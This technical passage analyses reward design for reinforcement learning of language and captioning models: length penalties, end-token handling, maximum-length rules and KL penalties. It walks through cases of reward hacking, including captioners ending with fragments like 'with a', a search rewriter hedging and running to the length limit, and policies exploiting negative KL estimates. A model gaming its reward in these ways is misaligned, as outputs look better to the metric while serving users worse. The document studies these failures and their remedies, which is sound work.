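The experiment in the blog post *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* shows why it helps to check what a model did before calling its behaviour an exploit. The post describes an attempt to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts in 20 characters. The reward was −|20 − length|, with a small KL penalty and no term for the content of the summary.

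The model began to fill its limit of 256 tokens with random numbers, which neither raised its reward nor met the target. At 256 characters, such an output scores −236, while an ordinary one-sentence summary of 100 characters scores −80. The obvious exploit would have been to output any 20 characters, such as a row of full stops, which would earn the maximum reward of 0.

All eight responses to a prompt then had the same length and the same reward. Their advantages were zero, so the length reward stopped affecting the policy and only the KL penalty still did. The collapse happened within the first 1% of a pass through the data, and the reward stayed flat afterwards. The post attributes the collapse to the model trying to shorten its responses, but the published code and outcome do not explain why training moved in the opposite direction. The run is better described as a failure than as reward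 hacking. The post suggests a larger model, a lower token limit or a stronger KL penalty, any of which might have kept shorter responses in the sample.

### How RecGPT-Mobile-V2 lost its reasoning

The clearest case of a length penalty removing useful reasoning comes from the *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a system that uses an online shopper's clicks, favourites and purchases to predict their next search. For example, someone who has bought an electronic device may look for accessories. A teacher model writes a short rationale and one search query, and a smaller model is trained on these outputs. The smaller model runs on the shopper's phone, where each extra token adds delay and uses battery.

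The developers trained the teacher with several different rewards, each time from the same starting point and for the same number of steps. They scored the quality of each query by combining how closely it matched the shopper's real search, how well the shopper's behaviour supported it and the judgement of a frozen language model, Qwen3-14B. The judge's input did not include the length of the reasoning. Hard failures include empty queries, several queries in one answer and product details that nothing in the data supports.

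| Reward | Query quality | Hard failures | Outputs with visible reasoning | Median reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 65.5% | 8.5% | 92.0% | 52 |
| Quality only | 73.2% | 3.6% | 97.0% | 62 |
| Fixed length penalty | 64.8% | 10.5% | 0.2% | 0 |
| Penalty only for good queries above a fixed budget | 74.0% | 3.0% | 97.4% | 42 |
| Separate budget for each input | 75.2% | 2.7% | 97.0% | 24 |
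| Penalty strength adjusted during training | 75.7% | 2.6% | 97.6% | 20 |
| Penalty multiplies quality, with rank protection | 78.6% | 1.6% | 98.5% | 14 |

Under the fixed penalty, quality first rose to 72.8% with a median of only 6 reasoning tokens. This was almost the final quality of the policy trained without a length penalty, so a developer who stopped there might have concluded that the reasoning was unnecessary. As training continued, the share of outputs with visible reasoning fell from 72.0% to 0.2%, and quality dropped below its starting level. The penalty had removed the reasoning faster than the policy could learn to keep its queries tied to the shopper's data.

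With the length penalty, the policy wrote queries that read well but had little to do with the shopper. The judge's score for expression rose from 0.764 without the penalty to 0.806, but the score for grounding in the shopper's behaviour fell from 0.762 to 0.388, and the score for logical validity fell from 0.744 to 0.398.

Before the reasoning disappeared, it shrank for a time to a single token. The developers tested whether that token encoded compressed reasoning. Deleting it lowered quality by 11.08 points, but replacing it with a token from another response changed quality by only 0.23 points. The model needed some token to mark the switch to the final query, but the token's meaning had little effect on quality.

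The developers conclude that a rationale's length alone does not show how good it is. A short rationale may be enough because the shopper's intent is obvious, or it may be short because the model guessed a popular search without using the data. A long one may ramble, or it may connect purchases in different categories. The developers therefore apply the length penalty only when at least two responses to the same input pass a quality threshold and differ in length.

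They made it one-sided because an exact target would invite padding and a reward for ever shorter text would invite guessing. For each input, the program sets a budget B at a low quantile of the lengths of the good responses, within fixed limits. The excess cost of a rationale of L tokens is

C = max(0, L − B) / max(B, 1)

up to a cap, and a good query of quality Q earns Q · e^(−λC). A rationale below the budget gains nothing from further shortening.

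Suppose a fixed penalty subtracts 0.01 per token. A grounded query with quality 0.8 and 40 tokens of reasoning then scores 0.4, below an unsupported guess with quality 0.5 and no reasoning. Under the new formula, with a budget of 20 tokens and λ at 0.2, the grounded query scores 0.8 × e^(−0.2) = 0.65. The guess fails the quality threshold and keeps its 0.5. If λ were 1, the grounded query would score only 0.29, again below the guess, so the developers also set a minimum reward for good queries. When the penalty would still reverse a clear difference in quality, they weaken it or switch it off for that group.

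The penalty is one-sided only within a single round of training. The program recalculates the budget from the policy's latest responses, so the budget can shrink as the responses get shorter, down to its fixed minimum. The quality threshold then has to stop the policy from dropping evidence it needs.

The threshold depends heavily on the judge, whose scores also appear to make up much of the reported quality. The gain to 78.6% is therefore less certain, because the final policy was trained on those same scores. This does not weaken the evidence of collapse under the fixed penalty, where quality was also part of the reward but fell because the policy could gain more by removing tokens.

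### Separating length from correctness

Peng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for mathematics, where a program can check the answer. They find two faults in rewards that combine correctness with length. First, wrong answers lower the baseline, as explained earlier, so a correct answer of ordinary length can look too long. Second, a fixed weight on length ignores difficulty, so on a hard problem the penalty for a long but necessary derivation can outweigh the reward for solving it.

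Their remedy calculates two advantages and subtracts one from the other:

A = A_accuracy − β · A_length

The accuracy advantage is a response's score (1 or 0) minus the average score of the other responses. The length advantage is zero for wrong answers. For each correct answer, the program calculates z, the number of standard deviations its length lies from the average length of correct answers, and converts z to a value between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). It then subtracts the average value of the other correct answers and multiplies the result by the share of responses that were correct.

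Suppose four of eight responses are correct, with lengths of 200, 400, 600 and 800 tokens, and β is 0.2. Each correct answer has an accuracy advantage of 0.57. Length raises this to 0.61 for the shortest and lowers it to 0.53 for the longest, so training still reinforces both. If the group contained only the four correct responses, the accuracy advantage would be zero and length would contribute +0.08 for the shortest and −0.08 for the longest. Because the formula measures length in standard deviations, lengths of 200, 201, 202 and 203 tokens would give the same values. The method limits the pressure to shorten correct answers, but it can still apply that pressure when their lengths barely differ.

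| Model and training | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy | AIME 2025 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 1.5B, start | 81.2% | 1,683 | 21.9% | 12,158 |
| No length penalty | 85.1% | 1,921 | 25.0% | 11,202 |
| Plain length penalty | 76.1% | 421 | 23.3% | 10,160 |
| Separate advantages | 85.0% | 1,211 | 26.5% | 9,616 |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B, start | 86.9% | 1,700 | 31.1% | 8,301 |
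| No length penalty | 87.2% | 1,424 | 30.8% | 7,994 |
| Plain length penalty | 77.2% | 224 | 27.5% | 6,437 |
| Separate advantages | 86.9% | 672 | 29.8% | 6,109 |

Peng and colleagues summarise the saving on GSM8K as about 60%, which is right for DeepScaleR, but the distilled model saved only 28%. Most of the distilled model's improvement on AIME came from reinforcement learning itself, since training without a length penalty had already raised accuracy to 25.0%. DeepScaleR lost 1.3 points on AIME, or about six of 480 sampled responses. The method clearly avoids the large losses on GSM8K, but its effect on the hardest problems is small and differs between the two models.

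Adjusting for difficulty mattered most on hard problems. Without it, the distilled model's accuracy fell from 26.5% to 21.9% on AIME but barely changed on MATH-500. When the researchers kept the adjustment but returned to a baseline that included wrong answers, responses on MATH-500 grew from 3,248 tokens to 3,973. This seems to conflict with their first argument, that such a baseline makes the penalty too harsh. But a lower baseline does not change the difference in score between long and short correct answers, so it need not produce shorter responses.

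### Whether the penalty or the algorithm is at fault

Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA argue that developers have spent too much effort on penalty formulas and that most of the lost accuracy comes from the training algorithm. They used a very crude penalty, zero reward for any response over 4,000 tokens, and changed the algorithm in three ways.

They normalised advantages across the whole batch instead of within each group. With the same limit, ordinary GRPO steadily lost accuracy on AIME 2024, while batch normalisation began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about three points higher at a similar length. They also raised the upper clipping threshold, because the old one was blocking updates to words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "thus". These words made up about 1% of tokens but often introduced a new line of reasoning.

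The third change was to discard prompts on which all 16 responses scored 0 or all scored 1. At the start, no response earned a reward on nearly half of the prompts, mostly because the responses were too long. Later, every response earned full reward on about 40% of prompts. Without the filter, responses settled at about 2,000 tokens even though the limit was 4,000. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the policy overfitting to easy prompts. It is the closest reported case to a model learning to be brief on easy problems and carrying the habit over to hard ones. Their explanation is incomplete, because when every response in a group scores 1, none has an advantage for the policy to learn from. Still, when both kinds of prompt were removed, response length fell at first and then rose to use more of the limit.

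They also tested a difficulty-aware version that, after the main training, lowers the limit to 2,000 tokens for prompts the policy solves more than half the time. The table compares these methods with the others on the same 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model. AIME refers to the 2025 problems for Peng and colleagues and Tan and colleagues, and to the 2024 problems for Liu and colleagues.

| Method | MATH accuracy | MATH tokens | AIME accuracy | AIME tokens |
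|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 85.0% → 86.2% | 4,662 → 3,248 | 21.9% → 26.5% | 12,158 → 9,616 |
| Tan and colleagues | 84.6% → 87.2% | 4,820 → 2,762 | 24.4% → 24.8% | 12,109 → 7,649 |
| DLER | 84.3% → 87.0% | 5,500 → 1,652 | 29.8% → 34.4% | 16,916 → 3,551 |
| Difficulty-aware DLER | 84.3% → 86.7% | 5,500 → 1,484 | 29.8% → 34.4% | 16,916 → 2,888 |

DLER saved the most tokens, but the three groups did not train and test under the same conditions. Liu and colleagues allowed responses of up to 32,000 tokens in testing, twice the limit the other two groups used, which raises the starting length and makes the saving look larger. They also trained on 40,000 problems, compared with 2,470 for Peng and colleagues. Their comparison with Laser-DE, an existing difficulty-aware penalty, is fairer because they tested both models in the same way. Laser-DE reached 30.6% on AIME with 8,194 tokens,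 so it was less accurate than DLER and used more tokens.

When Liu and colleagues combined their algorithm with other length penalties, including Laser, changing the penalty formula mainly traded accuracy against length. This supports their view that the algorithm matters more than the formula, at least on mathematics and with models of this size. The other results are compatible with this view, because Peng and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both also changed how a length penalty enters the advantage, so their gains do not come from the formula alone.

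All four rows of the table show higher accuracy with fewer tokens, so a length penalty does not have to damage reasoning. Results for larger models were more mixed. The difficulty-aware version lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 55.6% to 53.9%, or about eight of 480 responses, while cutting token use by another 11%. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, a stronger starting model, fell from 66.4% to 63.5% after DLER training. Liu and colleagues attribute this drop to the public training data, which they consider too easy for that model. They recovered the accuracy by scaling the largest quarter of the weight changes by 0.7 and adding only those to the original model. The merged model scored 66.7% with 5,013 tokens, about half the original 9,899.

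### Telling efficient reasoning from skipped reasoning

Shorter responses at the same average accuracy are good evidence of efficiency only if the test includes enough problems that need reasoning. The RecGPT-Mobile developers tested how much reasoning helps by giving a model full rationales and comparing its predicted queries with shoppers' real ones. The rationales raised a word-overlap score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.023 on inputs that an independent model had judged easy and by 0.085 on those it had judged harder. A policy that always skipped its reasoning would therefore lose little on easy inputs, and a test made up mostly of such inputs could miss the larger loss on harder ones.

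A model trained with a length penalty is usually best compared with one trained the same way without it. Reinforcement learning tends to raise accuracy by itself, which can hide any accuracy lost to the penalty. Tan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model scored 3.1 points higher on AIME 2024 than it did before training, but 2.3 points lower than plain GRPO.

Which tokens a policy removes also matters. Zhu and Li define outcome efficiency as the share of a response's tokens written by the time it first reaches the correct answer. If a policy removes only later checks, this share rises and accuracy should hold. DLER's 7-billion-parameter model cut its reasoning steps by 56% in correct responses and by 82% in wrong ones, so the larger reduction came from attempts that would have failed anyway. Removing steps and testing again can show which of the remaining steps matter, whereas a step count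 cannot. When the RecGPT-Mobile developers deleted the stage that extracts evidence from the shopper's history, the overlap score fell from 0.308 to 0.281, but deleting the stage that lists candidate queries made little difference.

Repeated attempts can reveal losses that a single attempt does not. Pass@K is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in K attempts. Peng and colleagues' policy stayed ahead of its starting model for every K up to 16. DLER's 7-billion-parameter model matched its starting model on one attempt at AIME 2024, but it needed 256 attempts to solve 83.3% of the problems, a share that the original reached with 16. Its 256 attempts still took less time than the original's 16, 85 seconds against 221, because each was so short. The gap suggests that the shorter reasoning seldom solved some problems that the longer reasoning solved more often, although with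 only 30 problems in the test, one or two hard ones could account for it.

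## End-of-text tokens and maximum lengths

To score a response, a program needs a defined end point. Normally the model marks the end with an end-of-text token, and the software stops generating when that token appears. If it never appears, the software cuts the response off at a maximum length. Developers therefore have to decide whether the end token counts towards the score and how to treat responses that reach the limit, and a policy can exploit either decision.

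### Captions that ended in "with a"

In *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (2016), Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues at IBM used reinforcement learning to train a model that describes photographs. The model first learned to imitate human captions from the MSCOCO dataset, which has five for each of 113,287 training images. The researchers then rewarded it according to CIDEr-D, a score for how closely a caption's wording matches the human captions of the same image.

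CIDEr-D compares runs of one to four words. A run gets more weight if it is frequent in an image's captions and less if it is common across all images (*Microsoft COCO Captions*, 2015). "A giraffe" therefore counts for much more than "with a".

The metric's designers expected people to game it. *CIDEr* (2014), which introduced the metric, describes two safeguards. The first multiplies the score by

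exp( −(l_c − l_r)² / (2σ²) )

where l_c and l_r are the lengths of the caption and the human reference in words, and σ is 6. A caption one word too short keeps 98.6% of its score, and one six words too short keeps 61%. A model could pass this check by repeating words it was confident about until the caption was long enough. The second safeguard therefore limits the credit for a run to the number of times it occurs in the reference. *CIDEr-R* (2021) later criticised the length check because a gap of six words costs the same whether the reference is short or long.

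Rennie and colleagues trained with both safeguards but at first left the end token out of the score. Fragments such as "with a" and "and a" soon accounted for most of the gains in the metric.

A simplified calculation, using only pairs of adjacent words and a single reference caption, shows why. Suppose the human caption is "a man on a horse with a hat", and the model can identify everything except the hat. The weights are logarithms, so a pair found in a third of all images gets about 1 and a pair found in one image in fifty gets about 4. Let "a man", "on a" and "with a" have weight 1 and all other pairs weight 4. Each caption's total is the sum of its pairs' squared weights. The similarity of two captions is the same sum over only the pairs they share, divided by the square root of the product of their totals.

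1. "A man on a horse" has a total of 34, all of it shared with the reference, whose total is 67. The similarity is 0.71. The caption is three words short, so the length check reduces the score to 0.63.
2. Adding "with a" brings in two more matching pairs, "horse with" and "with a", and raises the similarity to 0.87. The caption is now only one word short, so the score is 0.86.
3. Adding a wrong guess, such as "bag", makes the length exactly right. But "a bag" matches nothing in the reference, and the score falls to 0.76.

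The length check favoured the fragment because two extra words brought the caption closer to the expected length. Guessing the last word would be worthwhile only if the model were right more than 42% of the time.

### Why counting the end token worked

Rennie and colleagues solved the problem by treating the end token as a word. In human captions, the end token often follows a noun but hardly ever follows "a". The standard software treats an unseen run of words as if it occurred in one image, which gives it the highest possible weight, about 12 with this dataset. The fragment now contains a heavily weighted pair that matches nothing in the image's human captions.

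| Caption | Score without the end token | Score with the end token |
|---|---|---|
| a man on a horse | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| a man on a horse with a | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| a man on a horse with a bag | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| a man on a horse with a hat | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The fragment drops from second place to last. Every caption contains the end token, so the token has no weight by itself and the whole effect comes from the words before it.

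Rennie and colleagues report that this change completely eliminated fragments, but it does not discourage invented details. In the example, the caption with the wrong guess still scores higher than the shorter caption with no error. For a photograph of a boat in an unusual place, one of the trained models proposed "a scooter parked in front of a building with a building". The sentence is complete, but ending it with "with a building" is no more informative than ending it with "with a".

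The reward has to cover a sampled sequence through its first end token and no further. During training, a sequence can continue past that token, although the finished model would stop there. If the first end token receives no reward, training does not reinforce the decision to stop, and Rennie and colleagues warn that this leads to run-on captions. If later words receive reward, the policy learns from text that no user would read.

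Phan, Henter and colleagues (2017) encountered the same exploit in *Consensus-based Sequence Training for Video Captioning* when they trained a model to describe short videos. The model produced captions such as "a girl is applying makeup to her" and "a woman is talking about a". The researchers suspected that it had difficulty predicting the end token, while word pairs such as "to her" and "about a" were common enough in human captions to earn reward. Adding the end token to the reference captions largely prevented the fragments.

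Their best model raised the CIDEr score from 47.3 to 54.2, but its score on BLEU-4, a word-overlap measure that training did not optimise, fell from 43.0 to 41.4. Some of the improvement may therefore have been specific to CIDEr. Counting the end token also changes the CIDEr score, so researchers following SacreEOS, a later reporting standard, state whether they counted it.

A model can also stop too soon because it learned from short captions. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva (2025), in *The Devil is in the EOS*, trained captioning models only to make the end token less likely, with no reward for content. One model's captions grew from about 10 words to about 40. The captions mentioned 60.8% of the objects in the reference captions, up from 43.8%, but the rate of objects absent from the references rose from 2.4% to 7.3%. Longer training increased both invented objects and repetition.

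Blocking the end token during sampling worked much worse. On one test set, a GPT-4 judge gave the original captions 3.13 out of 5 for coherence, the trained model's captions 3.27 and the captions sampled with the token blocked 1.33. In the blocked condition, the models tended to string several short captions together. Blocking the token while sampling responses for reinforcement learning can also make the estimated KL divergence negative.

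### Responses that reach the maximum length

Language models that reason at length often reach the length limit before they give an answer, and developers commonly score these responses as failures. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a system for large-scale reinforcement learning, argues that this can penalise sound reasoning just for being long, and proposes two alternatives.

One is a penalty that grows as the response approaches the limit. For a response of L tokens, a maximum of L_max and a penalty zone of C tokens, the program adds the following amount to the score:

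- 0 if L ≤ L_max − C
- (L_max − C − L) / C if L_max − C < L ≤ L_max
- −1 if L > L_max.

Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a guide to reproducing published methods with the TRL training library, lists a maximum of 20,480 tokens and a zone of 4,096. A response of up to 16,384 tokens incurs no penalty, and one of 18,432 tokens loses

(18,432 − 16,384) / 4,096 = 0.5

The gradual slope encourages the policy to finish a little sooner, even when it can't yet finish well within the limit. But like other length penalties, it can also encourage guessing.

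The other alternative is overlong filtering, which leaves cut-off responses out of the training loss. *DAPO* reports that filtering made training more stable and improved performance. Filtering avoids penalising a sound derivation that is unfinished, but it also removes the direct penalty for never finishing.

Suppose a group of eight responses to a hard problem contains one correct answer, five wrong answers and two cut-off responses that score 0. Under standard GRPO, the correct answer has an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven responses have −0.38. Filtering removes the pressure against the two cut-off responses but keeps it against the five finished wrong answers. If the policy's probabilities match these proportions, the softmax calculation used earlier can be applied to one small update. With filtering, cut-off responses gain about 35% of the probability that finished wrong answers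 lose, compared with 13% without filtering.

The limited experimental evidence supports this. *VL Norm* (2025) compared both alternatives on an arithmetic puzzle with a 3-billion-parameter model. Filtering produced the longest responses, probably because those that ran over the limit incurred no penalty. The gradual penalty produced the shortest, which restricted the policy's exploration and lowered its performance. Neither alternative helped in that setting, although the comparison comes from a paper promoting a different method. Chen and colleagues also found that responses grew longer and accuracy fell when they excluded unfinished responses from training. In the blog post *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, kalomaze adds that users receive the overlong responses too, so training without them optimises for conditions that don't exist in use.

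Hugging Face's settings for reproducing *DAPO* switch on both the length penalty and the filter for unfinished responses. A response that finishes after 20,000 tokens loses 0.88. A response that never finishes has a nominal penalty of 1, but the filter removes it from the loss, so training does not directly discourage it. Its low score still lowers the group's average, which makes the finished responses look slightly better. Even so, a policy that is already past 16,384 tokens can lose less by running on than by stopping, so a developer who uses both settings should track how many responses reach the limit.

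### A query rewriter that hedged

The clearest example of a policy exploiting a maximum length comes from TikTok's video search. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that rewrites a search query using the last video the user watched. For example, if someone searches for "jaguar" after watching a wildlife video, the model might write "jaguar hunting in the rainforest". TikTok's existing relevance model then uses the rewrite as an additional signal to rank videos.

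Nobody can say for certain which rewrite is best, so the developers based the reward on users' behaviour:

r_base = (S_pos^1.1 / S_neg) × (S_pos / S_rand)^0.05

The relevance model scores how well each video matches the rewrite. S_pos is the average score for videos that users tended to click, S_neg is the average for videos they tended to ignore, and S_rand is the average for five random videos. For each query, the policy generates 30 rewrites of at most 30 tokens. Training mainly compares the two highest-reward rewrites to the two lowest-reward ones.

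During a pilot deployment, the rewrites grew longer from week to week, and the share that reached the 30-token limit rose sharply. The reward measures kept improving. When the developers inspected the outputs, they found two causes.

The policy had learned to add clauses that covered several possible meanings of a query. A hedged rewrite for "jaguar" might mention the animal, the car and a sports team. The relevance model gives slightly higher scores to videos that share words with the query, and the videos users clicked covered more topics than the videos they ignored. Hedging therefore raised S_pos and left S_neg almost unchanged. If S_pos rises by 10% and the other scores stay the same, the reward rises by nearly 12%, even if the rewrite captures the user's intention no better.

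The length limit hid the second problem. The live search system uses only the first 30 tokens of a rewrite, so the developers gave the relevance model the same shortened text during training. A rewrite that ended properly after 30 tokens could earn the same reward as one that would have continued for hundreds more, so the reward did not discourage the policy from running on.

The developers responded with a penalty that has one factor for each cause:

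r = r_base × min(25/L, 1)^0.05 × 0.98^cut

L is the rewrite's length in tokens, and *cut* is 1 if it reached the limit without an end token and 0 otherwise. A finished rewrite of 30 tokens loses 0.9% of its reward, and one of the same length that was cut off loses 2.9%. These deductions are small, but training depends on how the rewrites for a query rank against one another, so a 2% deduction can decide which of two otherwise similar rewrites the policy learns to prefer.

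To test the penalty, Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the model on the same week of data and evaluated both on the following week:

| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 27.56 | 22.89 |
| Rewrites cut off at the limit | 82% | 38% |
| Total reward | 1.334 | 1.352 |
| Relevance to clicked videos (S_pos) | 0.374 | 0.394 |
| S_pos / S_rand | 11.38 | 11.83 |

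The penalty clearly made the rewrites shorter and more than halved the share that the limit cut off. The higher total reward is less informative because the paper defines it to include the penalty, and having fewer cut-off rewrites would by itself raise it by about 1.3%, almost exactly the difference in the table. The 5% rise in S_pos is better evidence because S_pos does not include the penalty. But the rise is slightly puzzling, since hedging was supposed to raise S_pos and the penalty should have reduced hedging. Perhaps a shorter rewrite states the most likely meaning more clearly, but one pair of training runs is not enough to tell.

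The penalty also doesn't prevent the original exploit. The policy can hedge without penalty within 25 tokens, and even a cut-off rewrite scores higher overall if hedging raises S_pos by more than about 2.6%. More than a third of rewrites still reached the limit.

Besides using the penalty, the developers retrain the model every week and deploy the new version only if three reward measures improve and four other measures, including the average length and the share of cut-off rewrites, stay within set ranges. Over five months, 16 of 20 versions passed. Three of the four rejected versions failed only on the measures outside the reward. In those three cases the reward measures were flat and the problem did not recur the following week, so the pilot is still the stronger evidence that a reward can improve while the outputs get worse.

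### Penalising a missing end token

*PPO Trainer*, Hugging Face's documentation for TRL's version of PPO, recommends subtracting a fixed amount from the score of any response that does not end with an end-of-text token. This penalty is off by default, and the examples set it to 1.0. Hugging Face suggests that the penalty can help the model write more coherent responses. The penalty also encourages the model to finish before the maximum length, which is 53 tokens by default.

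Under this setting, a missing end token always lowers the score, whereas a very poor text could score higher by breaking Ziegler and colleagues' full-stop rule. The right size for the deduction still depends on the reward model. If unfinished responses tend to score 2 points higher than finished ones, perhaps because the reward model gives longer responses higher scores, a deduction of 1 will not make the policy finish its responses.

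The penalty depends only on whether the summary contains an end-of-text token. A summary that breaks off after "with a" therefore avoids the penalty if an end-of-text token follows. Only the reward model's score can penalise the missing words, and a model trained on few such fragments may not do so reliably.

The check also depends on how the software handles the end of a response. Hugging Face says in one place that the penalty applies to responses that do not end with an end token, and in another that it applies when the model fails to generate one. These conditions differ if a response continues after an end token. They agree if the software discards everything after the first end token, and Hugging Face's benchmark command includes an option to stop there.

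The developer must also check for the right token. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva found that one of their captioning models had learned to end its captions with a line break, although its underlying language model used a different end token. A penalty that checked only for the original token would have treated every complete caption as unfinished.

Hugging Face reports a benchmark that used a penalty of 1.0 while training a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. An AI judge preferred the trained model's summaries 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the model before reinforcement learning. The benchmark had no run without the penalty, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from teaching the model to stop.

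## The penalty for drifting from the reference model

The KL penalty subtracts β log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)) from the reward to keep the policy π close to the reference model ρ. Written out, the average of the log ratio over the policy's own responses is

KL(π‖ρ) = Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

The divergence is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

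The penalty is meant to keep the policy producing text that the reward model can score reliably. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* for its TRL library warns that a policy trained without the penalty may fill its answers with exclamation marks or emojis. The FAQ recommends keeping the divergence from the reference model between 0 and 10 nats.

### The best policy under the penalty

The best policy has the form given earlier, because the average reward minus β times the divergence equals

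β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*), where π\*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z

and Z is the sum of ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Only the second term depends on the policy, and it costs nothing when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy.

The formula gives how often the best policy uses an exploit. Suppose the reference model writes some exploit once in 1,000 responses, and the reward model scores it one point higher than an ordinary response. The exploit then makes up 0.27% of the best policy's responses if β is 1, 13% if β is 0.2 and 96% if β is 0.1.

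An exploit that the reference model writes with probability q needs a reward advantage of about β ln(1/q) to become as common as ordinary responses, where β is the weight of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues set β to 0.03 when they trained on Reddit summaries, with rewards scaled to a standard deviation of 1, so a one-in-a-million exploit would need an advantage of only 0.41 standard deviations. Training may stop before the exploit becomes that common. In a test with a known reward, their policies were still well short of the optimum after two million continuations.

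The same β also led to quite different divergences on different random seeds. For some experiments the researchers therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted β after each batch:

β ← β(1 + 0.1e), where e = (KL − target)/target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

The penalty weight can change by at most 2% at a time. The target was 6 nats for vividly descriptive continuations and 10 for cheerful ones.

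### Fluent text from a reversed reward

The sign error that led Ziegler and colleagues' policy to write only sexually explicit text shows that the penalty can keep text fluent without keeping it acceptable. The intended objective was r − β log(π/ρ). Reversing all of it gives −r + β log(π/ρ), which rewards the policy for drifting. But the bug also reversed the penalty's own sign, so the two reversals cancelled for that term and left

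−r − β log(π/ρ)

The researchers describe the bug only in words, but this is the form that fits their result. The best policy under this form is proportional to ρ exp(−r/β), which favours text that the reference model could plausibly write and the reward model rates as badly as possible.

The divergence would not have revealed the problem, because the penalty was still keeping the policy close to the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues suggest a mechanism like the cord that workers pull to stop Toyota's assembly lines, which would have let any labeller stop the training.

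### Negative estimates of the divergence

Summing the divergence over every possible response is infeasible, so training programs estimate it from the tokens in sampled responses. The simplest estimate, K1, is the log ratio ln(π/ρ) of each sampled token. K1 is negative whenever the policy gives a token less probability than the reference model does. This is harmless if the tokens come from the policy, because the positive values outweigh the negative ones on average. If the tokens are sampled in some other way, the average can be negative, and subtracting a negative penalty adds to the reward.

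A minimum length can cause this. Suppose the sampler forbids the end-of-text token for the first 20 tokens. At each of those positions the reference model gives the end token a probability of 0.10 and all other tokens 0.90 between them. The policy gives the end token 0.99 and the others 0.01, divided among them in the same proportions as in the reference model. The sampler can draw only from the others, so every sampled token has a log ratio of

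ln(0.01/0.90) = −4.50

With β at 0.1, each token adds 0.45 to the reward, and 20 tokens add 9. The true divergence at each position is

0.99 ln(0.99/0.10) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.90) = 2.22

so the program should have subtracted 0.22 per token. The sampled text looks normal, since the sampler hides the change. Without the minimum length, the policy would stop at the first token 99% of the time.

Hugging Face's FAQ gets this case backwards, describing a policy that makes the end token very unlikely and the others very likely. If the policy gave the end token a probability of 0.01 and the others 0.99, the log ratio for the others would be ln(0.99/0.90) = +0.10, an ordinary small penalty. *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, quotes a version of the FAQ with the direction reversed, which agrees with the algebra.

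Hugging Face warns that a policy may find such a bug much easier to exploit than the real task, but reports no experiment. The usual update credits the sampled token with the bonus and makes that token more likely, which takes probability from the end token, so it doesn't lead straight to the exploit. More plausibly, the policy learns to stop as soon as the minimum length allows, and this tendency spreads to earlier positions, where the sampler never draws the end token and the consequences of stopping never enter training. Training can also reinforce earlier tokens that lead to positions where the bonus is available.

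Top-k sampling, which draws only from the policy's k most likely tokens, has a similar flaw. Suppose k is 5 and the reference model gives each of five sensible words a probability of 0.18. The policy lowers each probability to 0.06 and spreads the remaining 0.70 thinly over thousands of other tokens. The sampler still picks only the sensible words. Each has a log ratio of ln(0.06/0.18) = −1.10, so each adds 0.11 to the reward. A user who samples without the top-k limit gets one of the other tokens 70% of the time.

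Padding can cause the same error without any restriction on sampling. When a program generates several responses together, it fills the shorter ones with padding tokens until the longest has finished. If the penalty includes this padding, the policy can get a bonus by giving padding tokens less probability than the reference model does. At one-hundredth of the reference probability, each padding token adds 0.46 to the bonus. Hugging Face suggests using the end token as padding for models that have no padding token, so the program has to keep the first end token in the penalty and exclude the rest.

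Hugging Face's remedy is to sample from the full distribution with no minimum length. A small mismatch can still remain because developers often generate text with faster software than they use for training. According to Hugging Face's guide to published methods, the two programs can give noticeably different token probabilities from the same parameters.

A developer might instead set negative estimates to zero, but *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that this makes an unbiased estimate biased. Honest sampling also produces negative values, and removing them inflates the average. Another option is an estimate that is never negative. *MDPO* (2025), which trains diffusion language models, rejects K1 partly because it might reward "negative divergences", and uses K2 instead. The table applies the common estimates to the minimum-length example, writing ℓ for the log ratio:

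| Estimate | Formula | Value per token | Change in reward at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | ℓ | −4.50 | +0.45 |
| K2 | ℓ²/2 | 10.1 | −1.01 |
| K3 | e^(−ℓ) − 1 + ℓ | 84.5 | −8.45 |
| True divergence | – | 2.22 | −0.22 |

K2 and K3 remove the bonus but greatly overstate the divergence in this example. Calculating the divergence with both models' full probabilities at each position gives 2.22, whichever token the sampler draws. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) proposes a version that uses fewer computing resources. It does the exact calculation for the policy's most likely tokens and estimates the rest from one extra sampled token. In the example, the end token would be among the most likely, so the exact calculation would include it.

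Hugging Face's PPO software logs the average divergence from the reference model, and a value clearly below zero is a sign of a faulty estimate. According to the software's documentation, the total reward, including the penalty, should keep rising. But it could also rise because a false negative estimate turns the penalty into a bonus.

### How a small divergence can hide a rare exploit

Even an exact KL divergence can be small while the policy has changed badly in rare cases. Suppose a policy behaves like the reference model 99% of the time and otherwise gives a response that the reference model would write once in a million. That response has become 10,000 times as common, but the divergence is only

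0.01 ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 ln 0.99 = 0.08

which is far below Ziegler and colleagues' targets. If the reward model gives the rare response an enormous score, the average reward rises sharply at almost no cost.

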